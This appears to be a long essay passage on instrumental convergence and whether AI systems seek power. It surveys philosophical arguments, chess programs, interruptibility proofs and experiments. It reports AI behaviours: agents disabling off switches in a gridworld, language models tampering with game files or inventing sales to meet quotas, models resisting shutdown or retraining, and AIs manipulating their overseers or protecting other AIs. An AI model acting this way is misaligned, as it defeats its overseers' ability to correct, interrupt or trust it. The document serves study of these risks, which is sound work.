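The theorems may still have a narrower use. Turner thinks they offer an interesting insight into agents that plan with goals of their own, as opposed to optimal policies for a reward function. The mathematics is the same if R stands for whatever a trained system is trying to achieve. If the system compares the outcomes of its plans, cares about the future and could be aimed at many different outcomes, the results give some reason to expect it to keep its options open. Turner argues in a 2026 essay that whether trained systems meet these conditions is a question about AI psychology.

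Turner's optimism in the memo also has limits. He was arguing against the idea that a model trained to predict text, then trained a little on human feedback, would scheme against its developers. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. A commenter asked about training powerful models for an extremely long time on tasks scored by their results, until the models learned to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it and that agency might be broad, though he did not think disaster would follow by default. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train agents on long tasks, which is closer to what the commenter described than to the training Turner had in mind.

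## How much power-seeking follows from unknown goals

Suppose a company trains an AI agent that has goals, but nobody knows what they are. Turner and colleagues studied this case by counting rearranged reward functions in simplified environments. Several philosophers have since asked more generally how much we could predict about such an agent if we knew only that it was rational.

How much power-seeking follows from unknown goals depends on how strong a prediction we want. Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of the convergence thesis and adds a third that the argument for existential danger requires.

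| Claim | Content | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some things, such as power, would make a wide range of final goals more likely to be achieved | Will agents pursue them? |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things | How far will they go? |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Will they succeed? |

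Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows why each claim needs its own argument. Goal Realization is about one goal at a time, but a person has many, and some of them rule out robbery however useful the money would be. Most people also find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, regardless of their poor chances of success.

One argument for the catastrophic claim is that developers will deploy agents with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but endanger no one. The error would have to be much larger to cause a catastrophe. The agent might care far too little about people losing power, or value something else so much that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh humanity's loss.

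Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors on this scale. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone on Earth tumours so it could run trials. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, it refused and replied that the goal was to save lives without unnecessary harm. So the model understood what the instruction left out. But a superintelligent agent, like the AI at Pinker's dam, could understand this and still have a different aim.

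### Desires picked at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants Bostrom two large assumptions to test the rest of the argument. The first is that Sia, an imaginary superintelligence, will have desires. The second is that unless someone designs those desires carefully, we should treat them as a random pick from all possible desires. Gallow then asks whether rationality alone would make some of Sia's choices more likely than others.

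In his model, a world W is a complete way things might turn out, and D(W) is a number for how well that world satisfies Sia's desires. Sia chooses the act A with the highest expected value,

Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if Sia does A. "Random" has a precise meaning here. On average, we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well. A world is as likely to beat that average by some amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. And learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about any other.

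If Sia has only two options, we can't predict the choice, because random desires are exactly as likely to favour seizing a power station as leaving it alone. With three or more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average over those worlds, and averages tend to stay near the middle. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²), where P_A(W) is the probability that act A leads to world W. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others each have two equally likely outcomes. The spreads are then 1, 0.71 and 0.71, and Sia chooses the certain act about 37% of the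 time and each of the others about 32% of the time.

Sia is also biased toward keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Sia gets whichever of two worlds it now prefers if it keeps its desires, and a third world, in which it has *a* and different desires, if it changes them. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, the world with changed desires is the best only one time in three, so Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

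The last bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. Say Sia can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes in all, Sia will wait nine times out of ten, for the same reason that the robot with nine end states usually stayed on.

### Why resources are not on Gallow's list

Gallow finds no similar bias toward survival, better technology, greater intelligence or more resources. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't be sure what it would choose afterwards. He also says that being a billionaire might help him, but that he won't try to become one because he values his time more than the money.

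Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire power with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this reply assumes something about its desires. He seems to be half right. If the agent spends a year acquiring computers, what it gives up does depend on what else it wants to do with the year. But a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

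Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that keeping choices open is different from staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If Sia's desires are random, it is biased towards playing, because playing can lead to more choices. This separates the two biases, but only because the safe option leaves Sia nothing further to decide. Usually an agent that survives has more decisions ahead of it than one that doesn't.

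Resources seem to drop off the list mainly because of the assumption that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other. Ordinary goals don't fit this assumption. For example, a robot that wants to make coffee highly values every world with coffee in it, however the coffee got there. Money is useful to the robot because it makes more of those worlds reachable. It would not have this advantage if the robot's desires had no pattern.

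Gallow could answer that this supports his conclusion, since we now have to say what kinds of goals AI systems will have. The argument he was testing was supposed to work without that information. Thorstad draws the same lesson under the heading "Nothing from nothing".

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid assuming anything about how goals are distributed. If a goal takes time to achieve and people can cancel it at any moment, then making cancellation less likely makes success more likely, whatever the goal is. This is a good argument, but Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of this effect but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". An agent will act on the incentive only if the benefit of some available action outweighs its drawbacks. The argument also doesn't cover an agent like Russell's uncertain robot, which expects people's corrections to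 be useful.

### When power helps with any goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to state the part of the thesis that survives these criticisms. He also considers an agent with random goals, but assumes less about those goals than Gallow does. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that no goal is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes. He allows the value it gives one outcome to be related to the value it gives another.

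Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions, one of which ranks higher in power. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, and strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one. It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1.

How strong the convergence is depends on what "more power" means. Suppose an agent can choose coffee, tea or juice from a machine that delivers the chosen drink half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A better machine delivers the chosen drink 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Any agent that prefers some drinks to others will choose the better machine, so convergence is absolute. If the improvement works only for coffee, an agent that wants coffee will choose the new machine,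 but one that wants tea may not care which it uses, so convergence is strict.

Survival roughly fits this pattern. An agent that stays on can do nothing, with much the same results as being switched off, or it can act. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. All-purpose resources such as money and energy come close if they help with whatever the agent wants. So Tarsney recovers several of the instrumental goals that Gallow's model does not. He admits that the comparisons are idealized, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

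He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could be convergent, even in a fairly modest sense. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other nine. In another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, where it can rule that one out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. No ranking of the two positions by power would predict both agents' choices.

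This problem disappears at the extreme. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent in the model could prefer another position to it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. If superhuman AI systems have a good chance of getting it, Tarsney expects most of them to be tempted, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. If they live among many rivals of similar strength, as powerful people do now, the thesis may be of little use for predicting their behavior.

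The convergence thesis is therefore most informative in the situation that worries Bostrom, where an agent has no serious opposition. But power in Tarsney's sense isn't always power over people. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, and all would give way if anyone suggested something else. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has lost power to the others. Agents that want different things and won't give way are more likely to have to disempower one another.

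Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals. Gallow's results are less reassuring than his conclusion in this respect. He proves that Sia chooses any given option out of *n* with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 12.5% when there are four. If one of the four would disempower humanity, that is a very high risk. With a thousand options the guaranteed minimum is practically zero, so how worrying the result is depends heavily on how many options an agent really has.

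### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow most clearly supports desire preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its desires.

They distinguish choosing suitable means to a goal from having good reasons for the goal itself. The convergence thesis is about means. An agent is irrational about means if it fails to take the steps its goal requires. An agent that gives up its goal isn't irrational in this way, because it no longer has that goal. For example, if Bostrom's pi-calculating agent stopped caring about pi, it would have no reason to regret the digits it hadn't calculated.

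The idea resembles the view that rationality requires us either to intend the necessary means to our ends or not to intend those ends. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* argues for a version of this view. A student who wants to be a doctor but won't study can satisfy the requirement by studying or by giving up on medicine.

The timing argument seems convincing when a goal fades on its own, but it is less convincing when an agent has to decide in advance whether to let someone change its goal. If engineers tell the pi-calculating agent at noon that they will retrain it at one o'clock to write poems, its goal at noon is still to calculate digits of pi, so it has a reason to prevent the retraining if it can do so without setting back that goal.

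This also explains most of the conflict with Gallow. Sia decides whether to change its desires while it still has them, so it compares the results by its present standards. Gallow claims that this comparison usually favours keeping them, which could be true even if no rule of rationality forbids dropping a goal.

A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* calls the dispute a debate over words. The commenter thinks the agents to fear would want something incompatible with human values in the same way that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he cared about the people he would then kill. The timing argument leaves open whether AI systems will have such commitments. But it does mean that anyone who claims an agent will preserve its goals must argue from what that particular agent cares about, and that an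 agent whose goals drift may do nothing to stop the drift.

### More likely than what?

Bostrom's argument assumes that gathering resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that this depends on what "promotes" means.

The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires an alternative to compare it with. That alternative can't always be doing nothing. If a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin therefore says that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

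He illustrates the consequences with a man called Brett. Almost any goal would give Brett a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, since poison would kill him. But Brett is dangerous only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, nearly any agent has a reason to acquire enormous resources rather than none, but it will rarely have to choose between the two. We could even give every AI system a basic income, so that moderate resources were always available.

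The frightening claim is that nearly any agent has a reason to acquire enormous resources rather than moderate ones. Sharadin says this is false for many goals. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million, and a person who wants to be middle-class would fail by becoming extremely rich. More resources might always help with an open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi. But even if having vast resources would help, trying to get them is harder and can fail in more damaging ways.

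Sharadin is right that we should always ask what the alternative is, and his examples show that a desire for unlimited resources doesn't follow from every goal. But AI systems will regularly face a choice between continuing and stopping, whenever people press an off switch. The coffee robot has a reason to keep running *rather than* shut down, and a basic income would not remove that reason.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal. For a sand-counter, counting another grain does this, but buying a faster counting machine doesn't. Bostrom's argument fails easily on this account, but the account also rules out many ordinary useful means. Buying a ticket to Lisbon, for example, wouldn't promote a man's goal of seeing his sister there. Sharadin accepts that raising the chance of success might also count, which raises the question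 of alternatives again.

### The charge that the thesis predicts nothing

Arepo (2026) goes further than these critics in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction about the world, and that probably no definition could fix it. Arepo also counts the thesis among sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, which have seldom come true, and wants to replace it with a framework that has a firmer basis. Arepo does not claim expertise, and reports recently spending two or three hundred hours studying technical AI safety.

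Some of this criticism is fair. Bostrom writes of a "wide range" of goals and "many" agents without saying how wide or how many. Arbital suggests a threshold of 90%, but that figure is of little use until someone decides how to count goals.

Supporters of the thesis mean it to predict kinds of strategy, not exact actions. Arbital gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that technologically advanced aliens had built it even if we didn't know what it was for, because many different purposes would call for such a machine.

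Tarsney's definitions are precise enough to prove theorems with, so calling the thesis "incoherent" seems too strong. But his result about incomplete rankings supports a milder complaint, that we can't predict many choices from the thesis until we know more about the agent. Many useful generalizations have this limit. For example, firms prefer lower costs, but we can't tell from this alone whether a particular firm will move its factory abroad.

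Suppose researchers knew that some agents cared only about a long task, understood that they were about to be switched off, and could prevent it safely without giving anything up. If such agents regularly let it happen, that would also be strong evidence against the thesis. But researchers rarely know all this about an AI system.

### Limited goals, several goals and poor odds

An agent's incentive to seek power depends on how much more it could achieve with power, what else it cares about and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose an AI system runs a company's deliveries and could break into other firms' computers to get more resources. If it follows its instructions, it expects to get a value of K from its main goal. If it attempts the break-in and succeeds, it gets S. If it fails, someone switches it off and it gets nothing.

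Suppose also that obeying the law is worth W to the system, and that it loses W by breaking in, whether or not the attempt works. If q is the chance that the attempt works, the system breaks in whenever

qS > K + W, which means q > (K + W)/S

In the table, K is 95 throughout. The last two columns give the chance of success above which the system would break in.

| Main goal | S | If it doesn't value the law (W = 0) | If it does (W = 400) |
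|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver today's parcels | 100 | 95% | Never |
| Earn as much as possible this year | 1,000 | 9.5% | 49.5% |
| Earn as much as possible over a century | 10,000 | 0.95% | 4.95% |

With the parcels, the system would gain almost nothing by breaking in, so even without scruples it would do so only if success were nearly certain. For some limited goals, seeking power would be a mistake even if it were sure to work. Gallow's example is fetching someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, where stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk.

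With the goal for this year, valuing the law raises the threshold for breaking in from about 10% to about 50%. With a goal that spans a century, the same scruple leaves the system willing to break in for a 5% chance, because the possible gain is much larger. Thorstad thinks a catastrophe would require this kind of imbalance. A low enough limit on how much the system could value any gain would prevent the imbalance. If S could never be more than 495, for example, the scruple would always be enough to keep the system from breaking in.

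Having several goals doesn't always restrain an agent. If the system also wanted to pay for medical research, stolen resources would help with both goals and S would be higher. Even concern for people may only partly protect them. Clark points out that an AI that adds up everyone's welfare would have a strong reason not to kill people, but a much weaker one not to manipulate the few who can overrule it. If ten people oversee a system that serves a million, their welfare is only a hundred-thousandth of the total.

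None of the agents in the table would try with a one in 200 chance of success. But this depends on the agent judging its chances well. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, warns that training could give AI models a tendency to seek power for its own sake. Such a model might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a particular hack fits into a workable plan, so it could carry out a dangerous attack as part of a plan that had no chance of succeeding. Taylor expects this risk to arrive before the risk from systems that seek power rationally.

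## What game-playing programs show

Omohundro's usual example of a dangerous AI is a chess-playing robot. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and later programs are far stronger, but none of them has tried to acquire anything. People who think intelligence has no direction of its own can fairly ask why these programs haven't behaved like Omohundro's robot.

### How a program chooses a move

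A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions they lead to. Suppose White has two legal moves, A and B, and Black has two possible replies to each. The program estimates White's chance of winning as 0.9 or 0.2 after A, depending on the reply, and as 0.6 or 0.5 after B. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.5. The program plays B, although A could have led to the best of the four positions.

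Real programs look much further ahead, so they need ways to avoid examining every position. If the program has already examined B, it can abandon A as soon as it finds the reply that leaves White with 0.2, because A can't be better than B.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares two programs that search in different ways. Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, scored positions with a formula that its developers wrote and tuned. The formula added up points for features such as each side's pieces, how freely they could move and how safe the kings were. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second.

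DeepMind's AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions a second but chose them more carefully. Its neural network takes a position and estimates a probability for each possible move and the game's result. The search then explores many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search hasn't tried often.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. The training program scored each finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusted the network to bring its predicted scores closer to the actual ones, and its move probabilities closer to the choices the search had made. The training used no human games, and nobody programmed in the rule that a queen is worth more than a pawn. After four hours of training AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the rest.

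### A world made of board positions

AlphaZero's network receives information only about the game, and nothing about the computer, the opponent's health or the off switch. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the input as 119 numbers for each of the 64 squares. These encode where the pieces are and recently were, whose turn it is, and a few details such as whether each side can still castle. The output covers 73 ways of moving from each square, or 4,672 possible moves in all, and each of them only moves a piece. A more skilful network of the same design would only choose better among the same moves.

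More computing power would help AlphaZero win, since Silver and colleagues found that it played better with more time per move. But it never tries to get more computing power, because no move in the game would provide it. This illustrates the difference Thorstad describes between power being useful for a goal and an agent pursuing power.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, uses this point against Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its designers told it to search. The program cannot find a plan outside that set, however much computing power it has. Its skill also does not carry over to other tasks, even other board games. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. According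 to *Learning to Play* (2026), an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well, although the same learning method mastered both games.

Omohundro's robot has a reason to stay on because its goal includes future games. AlphaZero estimates only the result of the current game, and its search covers only board positions, so it never considers being switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that the robot's reasoning applies to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including committees and bacteria. This seems too broad, because AlphaZero chooses moves for their expected results but can't represent a threat to its own operation, so it can't respond to one.

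The blogger accepts that we could expect a program with options beyond the game to find the strategies Omohundro describes, but thinks this begs the question, because people would have had to give it those options. If someone taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it killed its opponent. This is a good point about blame, but it also means that chess programs are safe because their designers gave them only chess moves, and designers of other systems may give them more options.

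### Material, mobility and antichess

AlphaZero learned to rate chess positions higher for features that resemble resources. McGrath and colleagues took positions from human games and calculated Stockfish's scores for features such as material (the value of each side's pieces) and mobility (how freely those pieces can move). They then checked how well a weighted sum of these scores predicted AlphaZero's estimates at different stages of its million-step training.

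Material began to matter in AlphaZero's estimates after about 16,000 training steps, and mobility, threats and king safety after about 32,000. When McGrath and colleagues predicted those estimates using only the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled near the values that human players use. The method shows only correlation, so the network could be responding to something that usually accompanies mobility. But although training rewarded only results, AlphaZero's estimates came to favour having more pieces and more freedom to move them.

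AlphaZero also learned when to give pieces up, as an agent should if it values them only as a means to winning. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version trained for 16,000 steps often lost because it misjudged exchanges of pieces. The version trained for 64,000 steps sometimes sacrificed pieces for a long-term attack, and its less experienced opponent underestimated the danger.

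The convergence argument would lead us to expect these results, but they involve only one goal. The thesis is about what agents with different goals have in common, so it helps to change the goal while keeping the same board.

In antichess, a popular variant of chess, pieces are a burden, because a player wins by losing them all or by having no legal move left. Players must capture whenever they can, and the king has no special importance. While training on chess, AlphaZero quickly came to favour opening by moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. In antichess, Black can force a win against either move. If DeepMind had trained AlphaZero on antichess instead, it would presumably have learned to get rid of its pieces, since nothing in its learning method favours keeping them.

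Freedom of choice seems to stay useful longer than material does. A player with only one legal capture has to make it, so a skilled opponent can force a long series of captures. But freedom of choice also loses its value at the end, when a player with no legal move wins.

What counts as a resource therefore depends on the goal and the rules. For Bostrom's argument to work, most goals that people might give an AI must be more like chess than antichess. This is plausible for energy and computing power, because making coffee, earning profits and curing diseases all use them, and few people would want an AI that aimed to get rid of everything it had. But we learn this by looking at the goals and at how the world works, and we can't learn about either from chess programs.

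### How a learner comes to avoid interruption

Systems simpler than AlphaZero can learn to avoid being stopped, and whether they do can depend on how they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns an average reward of only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

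Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate how much reward an action will lead to, by adding the immediate reward r to a discounted value for what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action the agent actually takes)

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor to a place where its best action is worth 10. Half the time, people interrupt it there and make it do something worth 0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the walk earns nothing, Q-learning gives the corridor a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while Sarsa gives it a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If a detour around the interruptions is worth 6, the Sarsa agent will learn to take the detour and the Q-learning agent will keep using the corridor.

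Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, which means that even after many interruptions it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but it becomes so if it is changed to learn from the action it would have chosen rather than the one people forced on it. They also prove a weaker result for an ideal learner that can learn to do well in an enormous range of environments, though no real computer could run it. So great learning ability doesn't have to make a system avoid interruption.

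The proofs assume that an interruption overrides the agent's own actions, rather than being one more event in its environment, and that the agent keeps exploring. The agents also learn as though interruptions were not part of the task, so the proofs don't cover a system that has read about off switches and expects someone to use one. Orseau and Armstrong don't settle whether all learning methods can easily be made safe in this way, and one family they are unsure about includes the methods developers commonly use to train language models.

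*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple game in which an agent can disable its off switch. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing a point at every step. On the way it must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of getting stuck for the rest of the game, which represents someone switching it off. It can take a longer route to press a button that removes this risk, and an agent that maximizes its average score will do so. Orseau and Armstrong's proof doesn't cover this game, because the interruption is part of the environment. Leike and colleagues trained two learning programs on this game and on others in which the points didn't capture everything the designers wanted. Both programs learned to collect points quite well but did poorly on hidden measures of what the designers wanted.

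The agent's world is tiny, but it contains a button that prevents interruptions, and pressing it raises the agent's score on average. Pressing it takes far less skill than AlphaZero has.

A system may also accept interruption because it hasn't understood what is happening. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several language models a text version of the same game without explaining the goal or the symbols. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored very well on the hidden safety measure, but it had mistaken the interruption square, marked "I", for an item to collect. After walking onto the square and being stopped, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

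### Language models told to win

Language models, which developers first train to predict text, contain information about much more than the board. In 2025 Palisade Research told several of them to beat a strong chess engine, and some tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent.

In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) tried something similar with tic-tac-toe. The model was one move from defeat, because its opponent had two ways to complete a line and the model could block only one. Malmqvist told the model in writing that it could make a move, leave the game, or read and edit the files that ran the game, then recorded what it said it would do. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's r1 chose to tamper with the files under different instructions.

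| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Never consider a losing move | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Be evil, and aim to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Want only to win, and do anything to succeed | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |

The models could have proposed tampering in every case, but they almost never did when Malmqvist simply asked them to play or to win. This supports the view that ability alone doesn't determine what a system will do. However, the models often chose means outside the rules when the instructions put enough emphasis on winning, even though none of the instructions mentioned tampering.

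When told never to consider a losing move, the models left the game in more than half of the trials. Orseau and Armstrong mention a similar solution in Tetris, where a program learned to pause the game forever so that it would never lose.

Malmqvist's test has clear limits. Each model gave a single answer, and nothing it proposed was carried out. The description also listed editing files among the available actions, which may have suggested the idea.

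Broader tests suggest that training matters too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a task without doing what people intended. In one of their eight settings, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. All the leading models they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. In each of four pairs of models they compared, the one that had received further reinforcement learning on reasoning problems gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. Some of the increase may reflect skill, because the less trained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

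### Skill, knowledge and available actions

Tic-tac-toe requires hardly any skill, so great skill at a game can't be what leads a system to look for ways around it. The models Malmqvist tested differed from AlphaZero in the information they had and the actions available to them.

The range of actions available to a program seems to matter most. Suppose DeepMind had given AlphaZero the option to rent a second computer to speed up its search for the rest of the game. AlphaZero plays better when it can search more, so renting the computer would lead to more wins, and training would make AlphaZero more likely to rent it. The network wouldn't need to know what a computer was or have any general desire for resources.

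Broad knowledge matters because it can replace trial and error. AlphaZero would have to try the extra option many times before favouring it, which would give its developers a chance to notice. A system that already understood computers could work out at the first opportunity that a second computer would help, and could also anticipate that somebody might object.

Chess programs are good evidence that people can build systems that have superhuman skill and do not seek power, at least when every available action is a move in a game. They are much weaker evidence about AI agents that write software, spend money and send messages, since companies use these agents for their ability to act in the wider world.

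## What next-token predictors show

A language model trained only to predict text is a better test than a chess program of whether intelligence has a direction of its own. The model can discuss money, computers and off switches, but its training never rewarded it for getting anything done.

### How training scores a prediction

When a model learns to predict text, the training program scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after the words "a cup of", the next word is "coffee" 80% of the time and "tea" otherwise. If the model gives "coffee" a probability of q and "tea" the rest, its average score is

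0.8 × ln q + 0.2 × ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "coffee" | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | −0.93 |

Scores closer to zero are better. A model that is almost certain of "coffee" scores slightly better when "coffee" comes next, but much worse when "tea" does. The average score is highest when q is exactly 0.8, where its slope, 0.8/q − 0.2/(1 − q), equals zero. The model therefore scores best when its probabilities match the true ones.

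A simpler rule would encourage overconfidence. Suppose the score were just the probability given to the correct word, and one word had a 0.8 chance of being correct and another had 0.2. Reporting those probabilities would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming certainty in the first word would score 0.8. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that logarithms also keep the total the same when a question is split into parts. A model that gives one word a probability of 0.8 and the next 0.5 scores ln 0.8 + ln 0.5, which equals ln 0.4, the score for giving the pair a probability of 0.4.

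### Why fixed text gives no reward for steering

The training text is fixed in advance. If the model predicts "coffee" and the passage has "tea", the model gets a poor score and must then predict the next word from the passage as written, with "tea". A model that could change the text could improve its score by making the text repetitive, since the same word repeated forever is very easy to predict. In this kind of training the model can't change the text, so it can't improve its score by trying to influence later words.

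A writer known as janus developed this point in *Simulators* (2022), an essay about GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. If GPT were an agent that valued correct predictions, we should expect it to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and resist shutdown. But janus sees no reason to expect any of this from predictive training, which never evaluates the consequences of what the model writes. The essay quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote soon after GPT-3's release that the model "does not look much like an agent" and seemed to have no goals beyond completing text.

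People who hold the directionless view can treat such a model as an example of broad competence without aims. It comes close to the intelligence Boudry asked his readers to imagine, which understands without striving. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) say that large language models reason very well but don't appear to maximize anything, and that it is hard to imagine one consuming the world to recount its user's paperclips.

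This seems right about what training rewards, but knowing how a model was scored doesn't tell us for certain what it is like inside. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several things a capable language model might turn out to be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent seeking power. They think developers have a better chance of getting a system that only predicts than one with some other intended goal, because prediction is such a simple objective.

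### Characters that want things

A predictor of human text has to predict people who want things. If a story opens with a smuggler who must get radioactive material across several borders, the model will continue it with plans for bribes and visas. In *Simulators*, janus calls the model a simulator and distinguishes it from the characters it simulates. Similarly, the laws of physics govern both a general's plans and a falling rock without favouring the general.

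The model could just as easily write a customs officer who catches the smuggler. The smuggler may also fail through overconfidence, because stories often go that way. So a character's goal doesn't determine where the text goes in the way an agent's goal would. On this basis, janus proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis" that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals, at any skill level up to the limit of the model's own ability.

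Simulated characters complicate Pinker and Boudry's argument that AI systems lack the drives natural selection gave to animals. Natural selection gave people a fear of death, people wrote about it, and models learned to predict what they wrote. A model could therefore acquire something like an evolved drive from human writing. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives may explain "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs. Breaking these rules is risky for the system and doesn't seem to help with its user's task.

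Imitation could also explain behaviour that looks like instrumental convergence. A model that tries to avoid shutdown might have worked out that it can't otherwise finish its task, or it might be acting as a frightened person or a fictional robot would. If it is resisting for the sake of the task, the resistance should disappear once somebody else is certain to finish the work, whereas imitated resistance should depend more on how much the situation resembles a story about a threatened machine.

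Knowing whether a model has a goal or is playing a role helps in choosing a remedy, but it makes little difference to anyone the system harms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SurvAIval* that an agent only playing a character with a survival instinct can do real damage once it acts through tools. If the model issues a command to delete a file, the program that carries out its commands will delete the file either way.

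Models can pick up human restraint in the same way. Salib and Goldstein think a system that became intelligent by imitating people will tend to have roughly human goals. If so, it may have something like the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks. But they add that people are roughly aligned with one another and still fight wars over scarce resources. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous in a system that can run many copies of itself and share information between them very quickly.

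### How much ability prediction can require

A model trained on human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The author only had to multiply 89 by 97. A model predicting the text after 8,633 has to find the factors, which is much harder when the numbers are long. A scientist can report an experiment's result by reading it off an instrument, while a model that has to predict the result needs to understand what was going on in the experiment.

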